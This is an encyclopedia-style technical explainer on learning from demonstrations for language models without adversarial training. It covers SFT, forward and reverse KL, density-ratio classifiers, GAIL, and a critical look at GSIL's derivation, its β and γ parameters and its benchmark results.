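# Offline learning from demonstrations for language models without adversarial training

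## What does it mean to learn from demonstrations offline?

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns a skill from recorded examples of someone else using it. These examples are called demonstrations, and whoever produced them is called the expert. In *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025) describe the aim as approximating the expert's behaviour from such a dataset, and add that the imitator is not generally supposed to outdo the expert. Much of the field developed around robots and vehicles. Developers of language models now use the same idea when they collect prompts with good answers, written by people or by a stronger model, and train their own model to answer in that way.

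Most language models that learn from demonstrations do so by supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which raises the probability of the demonstrations. Adversarial imitation learning, which comes from control research, adds a second network trained to distinguish the model's output from the expert's. The model is rewarded when the second network classifies its output as the expert's. Several newer methods try to get the benefits of adversarial training with resources closer to those needed for fine-tuning.

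### The language model as a policy

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a prompt x, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying these probabilities along an answer y = (y_1, …, y_m) gives the probability of the whole answer:

π(y|x) = π(y_1|x) · π(y_2|x, y_1) · … · π(y_m|x, y_1, …, y_{m−1})

In reinforcement learning, a policy gives the probability of each action in each situation, and the formula fits that description in two ways. The prompt can be the situation and the whole answer a single action, or each token can be an action, taken in a situation that consists of the prompt and everything written so far. Both readings describe the same distribution. Because the logarithm turns the product into a sum, any loss built on log π(y|x) splits into one term per token. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026)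 point out in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* that this setting is a deterministic tree, which makes it simpler than the ones imitation researchers usually study. Choosing a token always adds that token to the text, whereas a robot's action can have an unpredictable result, such as when a wheel slips.

SFT minimises the average negative log-probability of the demonstrations, where θ stands for the model's weights:

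L_SFT(θ) = −E[log π_θ(y|x)], averaged over demonstrations (x, y)

At each position, the model receives the demonstrator's preceding tokens, and training raises the probability of the token the demonstrator wrote next. Roboticists call the same procedure behaviour cloning, with situations as the inputs and the expert's actions as the labels.

A demonstration records only what the expert did. In Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis's example of a car at a crossroads, the learner gets the label "turn right" but not the fact that the driver would have turned right 80% of the time. Distillation, a different technique, does supply those percentages. Nobody can evaluate the demonstrator's distribution over answers, π_data(y|x), and the dataset contains only samples from it.

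Those samples are enough for SFT. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence KL(p‖q) is the average of log(p/q) over samples from p, and it is zero only when p and q coincide. With the demonstrator in first place and the model in second, it separates into two terms:

KL(π_data‖π_θ) = E[log π_data(y|x)] − E[log π_θ(y|x)], with y drawn from π_data

The first term does not contain θ, so training cannot change it. The second term, including its minus sign, is the SFT loss, so minimising that loss minimises this divergence, the forward KL. This equivalence holds in expectation. But on a finite dataset with one answer per prompt, the loss keeps falling as the model puts more probability on that answer, even where the demonstrator would sometimes have written a different one.

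### Forward and reverse KL

Swapping the two distributions gives the reverse KL:

KL(π_θ‖π_data) = E[log π_θ(y|x) − log π_data(y|x)], with y drawn from π_θ

Reverse KL averages over the model's own answers, which changes the mistakes it penalizes most. Forward KL is infinite if the model gives zero probability to something the demonstrator does, but it penalizes answers the demonstrator never gives only for the probability they use up. Under reverse KL, the model can ignore half of what the demonstrator does and incur only a finite penalty, but the penalty is infinite if it gives any probability to an answer the demonstrator would never give.

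If the model can represent π_data exactly, both divergences have the same optimum, because both are zero at π_data. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) note in *How to Leverage Demonstration Data in Alignment for Large Language Model?* that reaching this optimum requires full coverage by the data and unlimited expressive power, which are rare in practice. The choice of direction matters when the model cannot match π_data exactly.

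Ke, Choudhury and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization*, have a small example. There are three actions, and the expert picks a or b with equal probability and never c. The learner may choose among only three policies: A always plays a, B always plays b, and M spreads itself over all three actions. Forward KL selects M, the one policy that covers both of the expert's habits, although M also plays c. Reverse KL selects A (or B, which ties with it). To avoid infinities, let the expert play c 2% of the time and let A slip occasionally. The divergences, in natural logarithms, are then:

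| Policy | Probabilities of a, b, c | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.49, 0.49, 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| A (one mode) | 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 1.58 | **0.63** |
| M (both modes) | 0.25, 0.25, 0.50 | **0.60** | 1.27 |

Textbooks call forward KL "mode-covering" and reverse KL "mode-seeking", where a mode is a peak of the distribution. These labels describe tendencies. For example, if M puts only 20% of its probability on c instead of half, its reverse KL drops to 0.30 and it scores better than A under both measures. Minimizing reverse KL favors dropping a mode only when covering it would put too much probability on outputs the expert avoids.

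How much of this carries over to text is less clear than the diagrams suggest. Ke and colleagues motivate the problem with a driver who passes an obstacle sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right. A steering policy restricted to a single bell curve averages the two and hits the obstacle. A language model has no such restriction at any one position, since it can put half its probability on each of two words. It is limited instead by finite capacity and by having little data for each of very many prompts. Xiao and colleagues argue that under these limits forward KL overestimates the long tail of unlikely answers, whereas reverse KL concentrates on a high-quality region, which is what a developer of an assistant wants. The claim about reverse KL assumes that the model settles on a good region, which the divergence does not guarantee. In the obstacle example, Ke and colleagues say that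 whether the learner always goes left or always goes right depends on where training starts and on the mixture of modes in the data.

The older control literature also tends to favour reverse KL, for somewhat different reasons. *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods* (2020) prefers it for safety, because it keeps behaviour near the demonstrations, though with less variety. *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* (2019) hypothesises that mode-seeking helps most when there are few demonstrations.

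Forward KL needs only the dataset. Reverse KL is harder to use in practice because it needs the value of log π_data for each answer sampled from the model. Sampling the answers is easy, but these values are unavailable.

### Reading a density ratio off a classifier

Estimating a density ratio avoids this obstacle. The density ratio of an answer is its probability under one distribution divided by its probability under another, here π_data(y|x)/π_t(y|x), where π_t is a frozen copy of the model that generated some answers. A ratio of 3 means that demonstrators give this answer three times as often as the model does. The reverse KL from π_t to π_data is minus the average log-ratio over the model's answers, so the ratio is enough to estimate it from those answers.

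One could fit a separate model to the demonstrations and divide, but Xiao and colleagues warn that in a space as large as language the errors of the two estimates accumulate. A classifier gets at the ratio directly. Mix equal numbers of demonstrations, labelled c = 1, and model answers, labelled c = 0. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a given answer came from the demonstrations:

P(c=1|x, y) = π_data(y|x) / (π_data(y|x) + π_t(y|x))

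Dividing by the probability of the other label cancels the denominator:

P(c=1|x, y) / P(c=0|x, y) = π_data(y|x) / π_t(y|x)

If a perfect classifier is trained on equal numbers of demonstrator and model answers, its odds for an answer equal the ratio of the demonstrators' probability of writing it to the model's. For example, if demonstrators write an answer with probability 0.03 and the model writes it with probability 0.01, the classifier outputs 0.75, and the odds are 0.75/0.25 = 3. With unequal numbers, the odds are multiplied by the constant α = P(c=1)/P(c=0), where c=1 marks a demonstration, so dividing by α recovers the ratio.

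This classifier is the optimum of ordinary logistic regression. Let p and q be the two probabilities of an answer, and let D be the classifier's output. The expected log-likelihood at that answer is p log D + q log(1 − D), and setting its derivative to zero gives D = p/(p + q). If D is the sigmoid of a score s, D = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), then the best score is s = log(p/q), plus log α if the piles are unequal.

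All of this concerns the optimal classifier, which a trained one only approximates. The approximation is worst where the two sets of samples hardly overlap, because the trained classifier can then separate them almost perfectly and its odds approach zero or infinity. Ke and colleagues raise a related concern about estimating reverse KL from samples, which requires learning an unbounded function. Learning that function accurately may take exponentially many samples.

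### The adversarial loop

Generative adversarial imitation learning, or GAIL, turns the classifier into a training signal. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, devised it for simulated robots. In terms of prompts and answers, it runs as follows:

1. Sample answers from the current policy.
2. Train the discriminator D, a separate network, to tell these answers from the demonstrations. In Ho and Ermon's convention D(x, y) is high when the answer looks like the policy's own.
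3. Use −log D(x, y) as the reward, so that an answer earns more the more it looks like a demonstration.
4. Update the policy by reinforcement learning to raise the expected reward, keeping each step small.
5. Go back to the first step and sample again, because the policy has changed.

Reinforcement learning comes in because choosing a token is a discrete act, so gradients cannot pass from the discriminator's score through the sampled text into the policy. The update instead raises or lowers the log-probability of each sampled answer according to its score. As a single objective, the loop looks for a saddle point of

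min over π, max over D: E_π[log D(x, y)] + E_data[log(1 − D(x, y))] − λH(π)

Here H(π) is the entropy of the policy, a measure of how spread out its choices are, and λ ≥ 0 is the weight on that entropy. Ho and Ermon used λ = 0 on every task but one. When D is optimal, the first two terms equal the Jensen–Shannon divergence up to a constant. This divergence is the KL divergence from the policy to the even mixture of policy and demonstrator, plus the KL divergence from the demonstrator to that mixture.

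The Jensen–Shannon divergence is neither forward nor reverse KL, and the literature describes it in different ways. *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* counts GAIL as more mode-seeking than behaviour cloning. Ke and colleagues found that Jensen–Shannon picked the spread-out policy M in the three-action example, as forward KL did. These statements are compatible because Ke and colleagues also found that Jensen–Shannon fell between the two KL directions when they varied the amount of noise in the policies. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), an algorithm closely related to GAIL, minimises reverse KL.

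The loop worked well in simulated control, where it was first used. Ho and Ermon report that GAIL reached at least 70% of the expert's performance on most of the harder simulated bodies, at nearly every dataset size. On a 3D humanoid, GAIL matched the expert at every dataset size, while behaviour cloning never got past 60%. Behaviour cloning did need less data on a simple reaching task. They attribute GAIL's advantage to compounding error in behaviour cloning. A cloned policy has trained only on situations the expert reached, so a small mistake takes it into an unfamiliar situation, where it makes another. GAIL trains on the situations that the policy itself reaches. Errors can compound in text too, since a language model continues from its own earlier tokens, though theorists disagree about how serious the problem is there.

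The price has two parts, and the methods that avoid adversarial training are mostly attempts to escape one or both.

The discriminator is a second network. Ho and Ermon gave it the same architecture as the policy, which added little overhead because each network had only two hidden layers of 100 units. A discriminator the size of a modern language model needs memory for its own weights, gradients and optimiser state alongside the policy's.

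The reward also changes during training because the discriminator is updated between policy updates. A falling reward may therefore mean that the policy got worse or that the discriminator got better. Ho and Ermon kept their policy steps small to guard against noisy gradients. That was not enough for Ke and colleagues, who ran GAIL and a reverse-KL variant on simulated control tasks and found both slow and prone to getting stuck at saddle points. They obtained reliable convergence only after mixing the true task reward into the signal with a weight of 0.2, which is impossible for someone who has only demonstrations.

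The need for sampling is another drawback, which many later methods reduce but do not eliminate. Ho and Ermon needed about as much interaction with the simulator as it had taken to train the expert from the true reward.

### Three data regimes that share one name

In robotics, "online" means running the robot, or at least its simulator. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis classify methods this way, listing behaviour cloning as offline and GAIL as online. The distinction is less clear for language models. Sampling an answer takes only computing time, so authors often call a method offline if it needs no new human labels, even if the model generates a new answer to every prompt in the dataset. Xiao and colleagues describe their density-ratio estimation as "entirely offline", yet half of their loss is an average over self-generated answers. Zeng and colleagues list inverse reinforcement learning,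 which recovers a reward from the expert's behaviour, as needing only demonstrations, but the alternating algorithm they present for it samples from the current policy in both steps.

It is safer to ask which answers enter the loss and how old they are.

| Regime | Answers in the loss | Kinds of method |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed dataset alone | Demonstrations | SFT, reweighted fine-tuning, some inverse reinforcement learning |
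| Dataset plus samples refreshed once per round | Demonstrations and answers from the previous-round policy π_t | Self-play fine-tuning, density-ratio losses that use self-generated answers |
| Fresh samples at every step | Demonstrations and answers from the current policy | GAIL and its text version TextGAIL, inverse reinforcement learning with online generation |

The middle regime is the one that causes confusion. All the data are generated in one large batch before training starts, and π_t stays frozen while the model learns. This is easy to run in parallel, but the data become stale. By the end of the round, they still contain mistakes that the model may have stopped making.

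*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) varies the age of the training samples. It defines s as the number of weight updates between refreshes of the generating model, so s = 1 is fully online and s = ∞ means no refresh at all. The main method was direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of a better and a worse answer, and the starting model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On Math500, a set of mathematics problems, the starting model solved 47.4%. Training raised this to 53.7% with s = ∞, 58.9% with s = 100, and 58.1% and 58.7% in the two fully online runs. On AlpacaEval, where a GPT-4 judge compares answers to general instructions, the win rate rose from 27.3% to 53.2% with s = ∞, 81.6% with s = 10 and 83.1% with s = 1. Refreshing the samples brought a large gain over never refreshing them, but doing so at every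 step added little or nothing more, and on Math500 the differences among the refreshed runs are within the reported error.

In their "offline" condition, the model generated its own training pairs once, before training, so the condition corresponds to a single round rather than to the table's fixed-dataset regime. Methods that work in rounds usually refresh after a full pass through the data, which can be much less often than every 100 updates. The larger caution is that Lanchantin and colleagues used a reward model or an answer checker to decide which of the fresh answers were good. A learner with only demonstrations has no such grader, so it usually assumes that the demonstration is always better than its own answer.

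## How can a classification loss replace the discriminator?

GAIL trains a separate discriminator because π_data(y|x) can't be computed. But a language model gives an exact probability for any answer, so the density ratio between the policy in training and a frozen copy is easy to compute. This ratio can be the classifier's score, so that training the classifier also trains the policy.

Generalized self-imitation learning (GSIL), which Xiao and colleagues proposed in 2024, uses this idea directly. In the algorithm listings in Zeng and colleagues, GAIL takes a class of policies and a separate class of discriminators as inputs, whereas self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), a close relative of GSIL, needs only the policies.

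### From reverse KL to a reward

Xiao and colleagues start from the reverse KL. Minimising it is the same as maximising its negative:

max over θ: E[log π_data(y|x) − log π_θ(y|x)], with y drawn from π_θ

Subtracting log π_t(y|x) from both terms leaves their difference unchanged:

max over θ: E[log(π_data(y|x)/π_t(y|x))] − E[log(π_θ(y|x)/π_t(y|x))]

The second average is KL(π_θ‖π_t), which measures how far the policy has moved from the frozen copy. The first is the average of a quantity that can be treated as a reward, r(x, y) = log(π_data(y|x)/π_t(y|x)). The objective becomes

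max over θ: E[r(x, y)] − KL(π_θ‖π_t)

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) also maximizes a reward minus a penalty for drifting from a frozen model, but it learns the reward from people's preferences between answers. GSIL's reward depends only on the demonstrators and the frozen copy, so it stays fixed for a whole round, whereas GAIL's reward changes with every discriminator update.

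One could stop here, train a classifier to estimate r, and run reinforcement learning on the result. Xiao and colleagues reject this because the two stages together cost far more than SFT. They use the fact that the objective has a known solution. For any reward r, define

π*(y|x) = π_t(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)) / Z(x), where Z(x) = Σ_y π_t(y|x) · exp(r(x, y))

Substituting this into the objective gives −KL(π_θ‖π*) + log Z(x). The second term does not depend on θ, and the first reaches its maximum of zero when π_θ = π*.

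Z(x) is usually hard to compute because it sums over every possible answer to the prompt. Here exp(r) is the density ratio π_data(y|x)/π_t(y|x), so π_t cancels and Z(x) = Σ_y π_data(y|x) = 1. This requires only that π_t give some probability to everything a demonstrator might write, which a language model does.

The solution is then π* = π_data, since the reverse KL is zero there. The derivation is useful because it gives the identity r(x, y) = log(π*(y|x)/π_t(y|x)), with no constant left over, so GSIL can score each answer by itself. DPO relies on a similar identity that contains log Z(x), which it removes by subtracting the scores of two answers to the same prompt.

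### The policy as its own classifier

A logistic classifier trained on equal numbers of demonstrations and answers from π_t has the log-ratio log(π_data/π_t) as its best score. By the identity above, that score is also log(π*/π_t). GSIL therefore uses log(π_θ/π_t) as the classifier's score and adjusts θ until the classification is as good as possible. With two extra parameters, a scale β and a shift γ, the score and the loss are

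f_θ(x, y) = β · log(π_θ(y|x)/π_t(y|x)) + γ

L_GSIL(θ) = −E_data[log σ(f_θ(x, y))] − E_πt[log(1 − σ(f_θ(x, y)))]

where σ is the sigmoid function. The quantity β · log(π_θ/π_t) is called the implicit reward. One round goes as follows:

1. Freeze the current model as π_t and sample an answer from it for each prompt.
2. Compute the log-probability of every demonstration and every self-generated answer under π_t.
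3. Minimise the loss over θ by ordinary gradient descent, starting from the weights of π_t.
4. Stop, or begin another round with the new model as π_t.

The self-generated answers come from a frozen copy of the model, so the gradient does not have to pass through sampling and no reinforcement learning is needed. The frozen copy needs no gradients or optimiser state.

The gradient of the loss shows what training does to each kind of answer:

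∇L_GSIL = −β · E_data[(1 − σ(f_θ)) · ∇log π_θ(y|x)] + β · E_πt[σ(f_θ) · ∇log π_θ(y|x)]

Minimizing the classification loss raises the probability of demonstrations and lowers that of self-generated answers. Each example's weight in the gradient is the probability that the classifier assigns to the wrong label, so the weight shrinks once the policy has learned to classify that example correctly. SFT has no such weight, so it keeps raising the probability of every demonstration.

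The underlying statistical method is noise-contrastive estimation, which learns a model of the data by using logistic regression to distinguish the data from a known noise distribution (*Self-Adapting Noise-Contrastive Estimation for Energy-Based Models*, 2022). With β = 1 and γ = 0, the GSIL classifier outputs π_θ/(π_θ + π_t), which is the noise-contrastive classifier with π_t as the noise distribution. *On distinguishability criteria for estimating generative models* (Goodfellow, 2014) compares this method with generative adversarial networks, the image-generation method on which GAIL builds. Both use the same classification objective, but an adversarial network trains the generator to fool the classifier, while noise-contrastive estimation keeps the generator fixed and learns a model that is part of the classifier.

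Noise-contrastive estimation maximises a single function, and Goodfellow notes that for a smooth, bounded objective this is guaranteed to reach some critical point, though perhaps only a local optimum. Alternating updates to a generator and a discriminator have no such guarantee and may oscillate. The guarantee holds within one GSIL round but not across rounds, because each new π_t changes the objective.

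Goodfellow also warns that the choice of noise matters a lot. Unstructured noise is easy to tell from data, so a model trained against it tends to underfit. Text from a recent copy of the language model is much harder to tell from the demonstrations, so it works better as noise.

### An example with three answers

Suppose a prompt has only three possible answers, and the frozen model and the demonstrators give them these probabilities:

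| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model π_t | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Demonstrators π_data | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Density ratio π_data/π_t | 0.4 | 1 | 2.5 |

With β = 1 and γ = 0, the best classifier score for each answer is the logarithm of the demonstrators' probability divided by π_t's probability. GSIL's policy reaches these scores by multiplying each answer's probability under π_t by that ratio, which recovers the demonstrators' distribution, (0.2, 0.3, 0.5).

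Now let β = 0.5. The data have not changed, so the best score for answer 3 is still log 2.5, but the score is now γ plus only half the policy's log-ratio. To reach the same score, the log-ratio has to be about twice as large, which squares the ratios to 0.16, 1 and 6.25. Multiplying by π_t gives 0.08, 0.3 and 1.25, which add up to 1.63 rather than 1. A shift of γ = 0.5 · log 1.63 ≈ 0.244 corrects for this exactly, and the optimum is about (0.05, 0.18, 0.77). The trained policy would therefore choose answer 3 more than three-quarters of the time, although demonstrators choose it only half the time.

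The general formula comes from setting the policy's score equal to the best score, β · log(π_θ/π_t) + γ = log(π_data/π_t), and solving for the policy:

π_θ(y|x) = π_t(y|x) · (π_data(y|x)/π_t(y|x))^(1/β) · exp(−γ/β)

The last factor has to make the probabilities sum to one, which fixes the shift at

γ(x) = β · log Σ_y π_t(y|x) · (π_data(y|x)/π_t(y|x))^(1/β)

When γ takes this value, the optimal policy is proportional to π_t · (π_data/π_t)^(1/β). At β = 1, the sum is one and γ is zero. The policy overshoots the data when β is below one and undershoots it when β is above one. In the example, β = 2 would give (0.34, 0.32, 0.34). The required γ also depends on the prompt, but GSIL uses a single γ for the whole dataset. Using the wrong γ does not remove the overshoot. If γ stays at 0 with β = 0.5, the best policy whose probabilities sum to one is about (0.07, 0.24, 0.68).

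The effect becomes extreme at small β. Xiao and colleagues tuned β over the values 0.01, 0.1 and 1. In the example, β = 0.1 raises the ratios to the tenth power, and the optimum puts more than 99.9% of the probability on answer 3. Real training stops far short of such an optimum because it takes a limited number of small steps from π_t, but β still determines how far the policy must move to reach the optimum.

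Overshooting can prevent repeated rounds from converging. If training reaches the optimum each time, each round multiplies the gap between log π_t and log π_data by 1 − 1/β, apart from the normalising constant. With β = 0.5 that factor is −1, so a second round starting from (0.05, 0.18, 0.77) returns the policy exactly to (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), and a third would overshoot again. The rounds converge to π_data only if β is greater than 0.5.

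### Six losses, five of which recover the ratio

The argument holds for any loss whose best score is the log-ratio, not just logistic regression. Xiao and colleagues list six candidates, each with a penalty ℓ₁ on demonstrations and a penalty ℓ₋₁ on self-generated answers. The last column gives the score that minimises π_data · ℓ₁(f) + π_t · ℓ₋₁(f) for a single answer.

| Loss | ℓ₁(f), demonstrations | ℓ₋₁(f), self-generated answers | Best score f |
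|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | log(1 + e^(−f)) | log(1 + e^f) | log(π_data/π_t) |
| Brier | (1 − σ(f))² | σ(f)² | log(π_data/π_t) |
| Exponential | e^(−f/2) | e^(f/2) | log(π_data/π_t) |
| KLIEP | −f | e^f | log(π_data/π_t) |
| LSIF | −e^f | ½e^(2f) | log(π_data/π_t) |
| Hinge | max(0, 1 − f) | max(0, 1 + f) | +1 or −1 |

KLIEP (Kullback–Leibler importance estimation procedure) and LSIF (least-squares importance fitting) are methods for estimating density ratios. For KLIEP, the derivative of the loss with respect to f at one answer is −π_data + π_t · e^f, which is zero when e^f equals the ratio π_data/π_t. The other entries follow in the same way.

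The hinge loss, used in support vector machines, is the exception. Its best score is +1 for any answer that demonstrators give more often than the model and −1 for any answer they give less often, whatever the size of the difference. A policy trained with it therefore learns whether to raise or lower each answer's probability, but not by how much. If demonstrators and the model give an answer equally often, every score from −1 to +1 is equally good. In the three-answer example with β = 1 and γ = 0, the hinge optimum is about (0.18, 0.27, 0.54). It would be the same if demonstrators chose the answers with probabilities (0.05, 0.3, 0.65), because the signs of the log-ratios would not change.

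The five other losses share an optimum but differ in how heavily they penalize mistakes. The Brier penalty never exceeds one, so an answer with a very wrong score has little influence on training. The logistic penalty grows in proportion to the error. The exponential loss grows exponentially when a demonstration's score becomes very negative, and LSIF does so when a self-generated answer's score becomes large, so a few unusual answers can dominate an update with either loss.

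At β = 1, the KLIEP loss, a member of the GSIL family, equals the SFT loss up to constants. Its penalty on self-generated answers is the constant e^γ times the average of π_θ/π_t over samples from π_t. That average equals the sum of π_θ over all answers, which is always one, so the penalty is constant and only the SFT term, −E_data[log π_θ], depends on θ. In training, the average is estimated from sampled answers, which adds noise that SFT does not have.

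### Is the loss mode-seeking?

The derivation of GSIL does not support Xiao and colleagues' claim that the method is mode-seeking because it minimises reverse KL. They credit mode-seeking behaviour with the method's better results in mathematics and coding.

The derivation uses reverse KL only to establish that the best policy is π_data, and forward KL would establish the same thing. It then minimises a classification loss instead. The two objectives have the same minimum at β = 1 but assign different values to every other policy, and whether an objective is mode-seeking depends on how it ranks imperfect policies. At β = 1 the KLIEP loss is forward KL plus a constant, so it is not mode-seeking. The LSIF loss is half the average squared error in the density ratio, which is not a KL divergence in either direction.

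The three-action example of Ke and colleagues from the previous section can test the logistic loss. Reverse KL was lower for policy A, which nearly always plays a, and forward KL was lower for policy M, which covers both of the expert's habits. The GSIL loss also depends on the frozen policy π_t, so the table gives its value at β = 1 and γ = 0 for three choices of π_t.

| Frozen policy π_t | Loss of A | Loss of M |
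|---|---|---|
| Uniform over the three actions | 2.42 | **1.52** |
| M | 2.20 | **1.39** |
| A | 1.39 | **1.09** |

M has the lower loss in every row, even when training starts from A. This matches the ordering under forward KL because the demonstration term heavily penalises A for almost never playing b, which the expert plays half the time. These three cases show that the logistic loss does not order A and M as reverse KL does, but they do not prove that it always covers modes.

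There is a more general reason to expect behaviour close to SFT. At the start of a round π_θ equals π_t, so every answer has the same score, γ. The average of ∇log π_θ over the policy's own answers is zero, because probabilities always sum to one. The self-generated term in the gradient therefore vanishes in expectation and leaves

∇L_GSIL = β · (1 − σ(γ)) · ∇L_SFT

With β = 1 and γ = 0, this is half the SFT gradient, a result Goodfellow proved for noise-contrastive estimation against a copy of the model. He called the method self-contrastive estimation when the model is copied again after every step, and showed that its expected gradient always matches that of maximum likelihood. Changing β or γ changes the length of the first step but not its direction.

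GSIL can therefore differ from SFT only once the policy has moved away from π_t, so slightly stale samples are part of what makes it a different method. Refreshing π_t after every update would turn GSIL back into SFT with extra noise, at any β. *Optimizing the Noise in Self-Supervised Learning* (2023) notes that the noise-contrastive gradient may have higher variance than the likelihood gradient, even when their averages agree.

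Small values of β concentrate the policy, which looks like mode-seeking in the three-answer example but has a different mechanism. Mode-seeking favours answers that demonstrators give often, while overshooting favours answers that they give more often than π_t does. Suppose demonstrators give one answer 60% of the time and another 40%, and the frozen model gives them 80% and 20% of the time. With β = 0.5 and the matching γ, the optimal policy gives the first answer only 36% of the time and the second 64%, even though demonstrators give the second less often.

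*Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026) also finds that SPIN minimises total variation distance with a linear loss and can be read as minimising a KL divergence with a logistic loss, so the choice of loss function determines the divergence.

### Does Bayes' rule supply β?

Xiao and colleagues introduce β when they apply Bayes' rule. They set the classifier's odds, corrected for unequal class sizes, equal to the density ratio raised to the power β. Bayes' rule gives the ratio to the first power, so β is an added assumption. They describe β as a way to trade bias against variance and cite earlier work on importance weighting, where a power between zero and one moves extreme ratios closer to one.

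In GSIL, a β below one exaggerates the ratios it was meant to flatten. The classifier trains on actual demonstrations and self-generated answers, so its optimal odds equal the true ratio between their probabilities, regardless of the equation assumed for that ratio. β multiplies the policy's log-ratio, so the policy must raise the true ratio to the power 1/β to match those odds.

A better justification comes from the reward-minus-penalty form. Putting a weight β on the penalty gives E[r] − β · KL(π_θ‖π_t), whose solution is proportional to π_t · exp(r/β), the overshoot formula. Here β controls how strongly the policy is tied to the frozen model, as in RLHF and DPO. This also fits the experiments of Xiao and colleagues, where a small β usually worked better and a large one kept the policy too close to π_t. But unless β = 1, the objective is no longer the reverse KL and Z(x) is no longer one,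 so the method loses the advantage of having no normalising constant.

A simpler reason for small values of β may be that answers are long. If a policy raises the log-probability of each token in a 300-token demonstration by 0.1, the log-ratio for the whole answer is 30. At β = 1 and γ = 0, the weight on that demonstration in the gradient falls to about 10^(−13) and learning from it stops. At β = 0.1, the score is 3 and the weight is 0.05. Scaling down the log-ratio keeps long answers out of the range where the sigmoid saturates, but it also puts the optimum well beyond the data.

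The shift γ has a similar problem. Xiao and colleagues define it as log α, where α is the ratio of demonstrations to self-generated answers, and say that it gives demonstrations an additional weight of e^γ. The published loss contains no such weight, and it averages each kind of answer separately, which corresponds to α = 1 and γ = 0. In the gradient, a demonstration's weight is 1 − σ(f_θ). At the start of a round, raising γ from 0 to 1 to 2, the three values they tried, lowers this weight from 0.50 to 0.27 to 0.12 and raises the weight on self-generated answers by the same amount.

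They report that accuracy improved consistently as γ increased and conclude that more emphasis on demonstrations helps. A different explanation follows from the overshoot formula. When β is below one, the required γ(x) is never negative, and it is positive whenever the demonstrators and the frozen model differ. Increasing γ from zero therefore moves it towards the value that a small β requires, until it passes that value.

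### Results on UltraFeedback

In their main experiment, Xiao and colleagues trained Zephyr-7b-sft, a chat model with seven billion parameters, on UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 62,000 prompts with four answers each from various models. GPT-4 had rated the answers. For each prompt, the researchers used the highest-rated answer, labelled "chosen", as the demonstration and discarded the "rejected" answer that normally accompanies it.

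ARC contains school science questions, TruthfulQA contains questions that invite common misconceptions, and Winogrande contains commonsense puzzles. GSM8K contains grade-school math problems, and HumanEval contains programming problems. In MT-Bench, GPT-4 grades conversations on a scale from 1 to 10.

| Model | GSM8K | HumanEval | MT-Bench | TruthfulQA | ARC | Winogrande |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
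| "SFT" | 28.13 | 26.82 | 6.25 | 40.35 | 58.28 | 76.40 |
| SPIN | 28.63 | 31.70 | 6.47 | 53.98 | 57.00 | 77.03 |
| GSIL, logistic | **31.84** | **36.58** | **6.89** | 55.43 | 57.76 | **77.43** |
| GSIL, Brier | 28.81 | 32.92 | 6.85 | **58.76** | 58.19 | 77.11 |
| GSIL, exponential | 30.52 | 34.32 | 6.71 | 57.19 | 57.03 | 77.31 |
| GSIL, KLIEP | 30.71 | 35.97 | 6.84 | 56.11 | 57.68 | 76.95 |
| GSIL, LSIF | 30.40 | 31.09 | 6.68 | 56.59 | **58.79** | 77.01 |
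| GSIL, hinge | 30.63 | 32.31 | 6.58 | 55.13 | 57.85 | 76.64 |

The logistic version beats SPIN on all six benchmarks, by 3.2 points on GSM8K and 4.9 on HumanEval. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so the 4.9-point gap is about eight problems, and the sampling error on a score near 35% is almost four points. Xiao and colleagues think GSIL wins because, unlike SPIN, it keeps the probability of demonstrations from falling. The hinge version recovers only the direction of the difference but still beats SPIN on five of the six benchmarks, which complicates any explanation based on density ratios.

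The row labelled "SFT" almost certainly reports the starting model's scores. *SimPO* (2024), a paper about learning from preferences, evaluated a Mistral-7B model that had been fine-tuned on UltraChat, a different set of conversations, but not yet trained on UltraFeedback. It scored 58.28 on ARC, 40.35 on TruthfulQA, 76.40 on the Winograd-style puzzles and 28.13 on GSM8K, all of which match the "SFT" row to the second decimal. *Latent Distance Guided Alignment Training for Large Language Models* (2024) describes zephyr-7b-sft-full the same way, as Mistral-7B fine-tuned on UltraChat.

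If so, the table compares the model before and after GSIL, and the gains over "SFT" include everything the model learned from 62,000 new answers. It does not compare GSIL with SFT on the same demonstrations, which would show whether the classification loss is worth the extra effort. The KLIEP row makes this omission more serious, because KLIEP at β = 1 is SFT, and the KLIEP version came within about one point of the logistic version on GSM8K and within one problem on HumanEval.

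Other experiments fill part of the gap, with mixed results. *Zephyr* (2023) started with a Mistral-7B model already trained on UltraChat and ran one more pass of SFT on the top-rated UltraFeedback answers. The model's MT-Bench score fell from 6.64 to 6.19, and its AlpacaEval win rate fell from 85.65% to 78.54%. GSIL raised the MT-Bench score of a similar starting model, which suggests it has a real advantage over plain SFT in conversation.

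The evidence on mathematics points the other way. *Discriminative Finetuning of Generative Large Language Models without Reward Models* (2025) applied SFT to the UltraFeedback chosen answers starting from the original Mistral-7B, with no UltraChat stage, and reached 45.26% on GSM8K, 13 points above the best GSIL score. The two results come from different starting models and different evaluation runs. Even for the same sequence of UltraChat followed by DPO, the first paper reports 30.55% and *SimPO* reports 21.76%. That difference is too large to allow a precise comparison, but plain SFT on these answers is clearly a strong baseline for mathematics and needs to be included.

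Xiao and colleagues also ran the logistic version for three rounds, with the model from each round generating the next round's answers.

| Round | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | HumanEval | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.43 | 31.84 | 36.58 | 6.89 |
| 2 | 56.73 | 31.95 | 39.27 | 6.91 |
| 3 | 57.81 | 30.51 | 42.15 | 6.97 |

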